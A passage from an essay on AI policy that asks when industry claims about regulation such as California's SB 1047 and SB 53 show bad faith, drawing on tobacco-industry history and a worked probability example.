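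Yew and Judge also discuss work by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who argued in 2025 that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy can delay regulation, as tobacco and oil companies did. Their criticism applies to anyone who asks for better evidence. The request is fair when the person asking says what evidence would be enough and helps others to get it. It is much less fair when a company keeps the evidence private. Yew and Judge note that the UK's AI Safety Institute often does not publish its findings from testing companies' models.

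### What motive can show

A bad motive does not make a claim false. Tobacco companies, which wanted lower taxes, warned that high taxes would encourage smuggling. Smuggling grew so much in Canada that the government cut cigarette taxes in 1994. The claim was partly true, although two Canadian manufacturers pleaded guilty in 2008 to helping people sell untaxed cigarettes. Researchers disproved the industry's warnings about restaurants by looking at sales. Pointing out who had paid for the warnings would not have been enough.

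Motive matters when the only evidence is the speaker's word. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a legislator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a law would drive a company out of the state. The company dislikes the law anyway, so it would object in 95 per cent of cases if the law would drive it out and in 80 per cent if it would not. An objection should therefore raise the legislator's estimate only to about 23 per cent, while a statement that the company can live with the law should lower it to about 6 per cent. This is why Anthropic's cautious approval of SB 1047 was more informative than OpenAI's prediction of an exodus, though a company may also approve of a law because it will hurt rivals more.

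A company's motive matters far less when others can check its evidence. Andreessen Horowitz had a large financial interest in defeating SB 1047, but its claim that the July draft set no minimum cost for fine-tuning was correct.

The strongest evidence of bad faith on either side would be private documents that contradict public claims, as in the tobacco case. Incompatible statements to different audiences would also be evidence. If a developer told legislators that a safety law would severely damage its business, and told its shareholders that compliance would cost little, it could not have been honest with both. Such statements will become easier to compare as AI companies sell shares to the public and have to describe their risks under securities law.

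Repeating a claim after someone has corrected it also counts as evidence of bad faith. Andreessen Horowitz apparently never withdrew its statement to two governments about the black box problem, although one of its partners admitted that it was untrue. That may be the closest thing to evidence of bad faith in the campaign against AI regulation. It is weaker than the tobacco evidence because nobody has shown that the firm knew at the time that its statement was false.

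People who warn about AI should face the same tests. An internal message in which an executive called extinction a useful story would be damning. So would a long record of warnings without any precautions that required sacrifice. On the second test, Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause unilaterally counts somewhat against it, while OpenAI's decision to stop its most advanced training for 11 days that September counts somewhat in its favour.

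California's SB 53 now penalizes frontier developers for materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that called a model safe while its own tests showed otherwise would break the law. No similar rule applies to a developer that exaggerates the cost of complying with the law.
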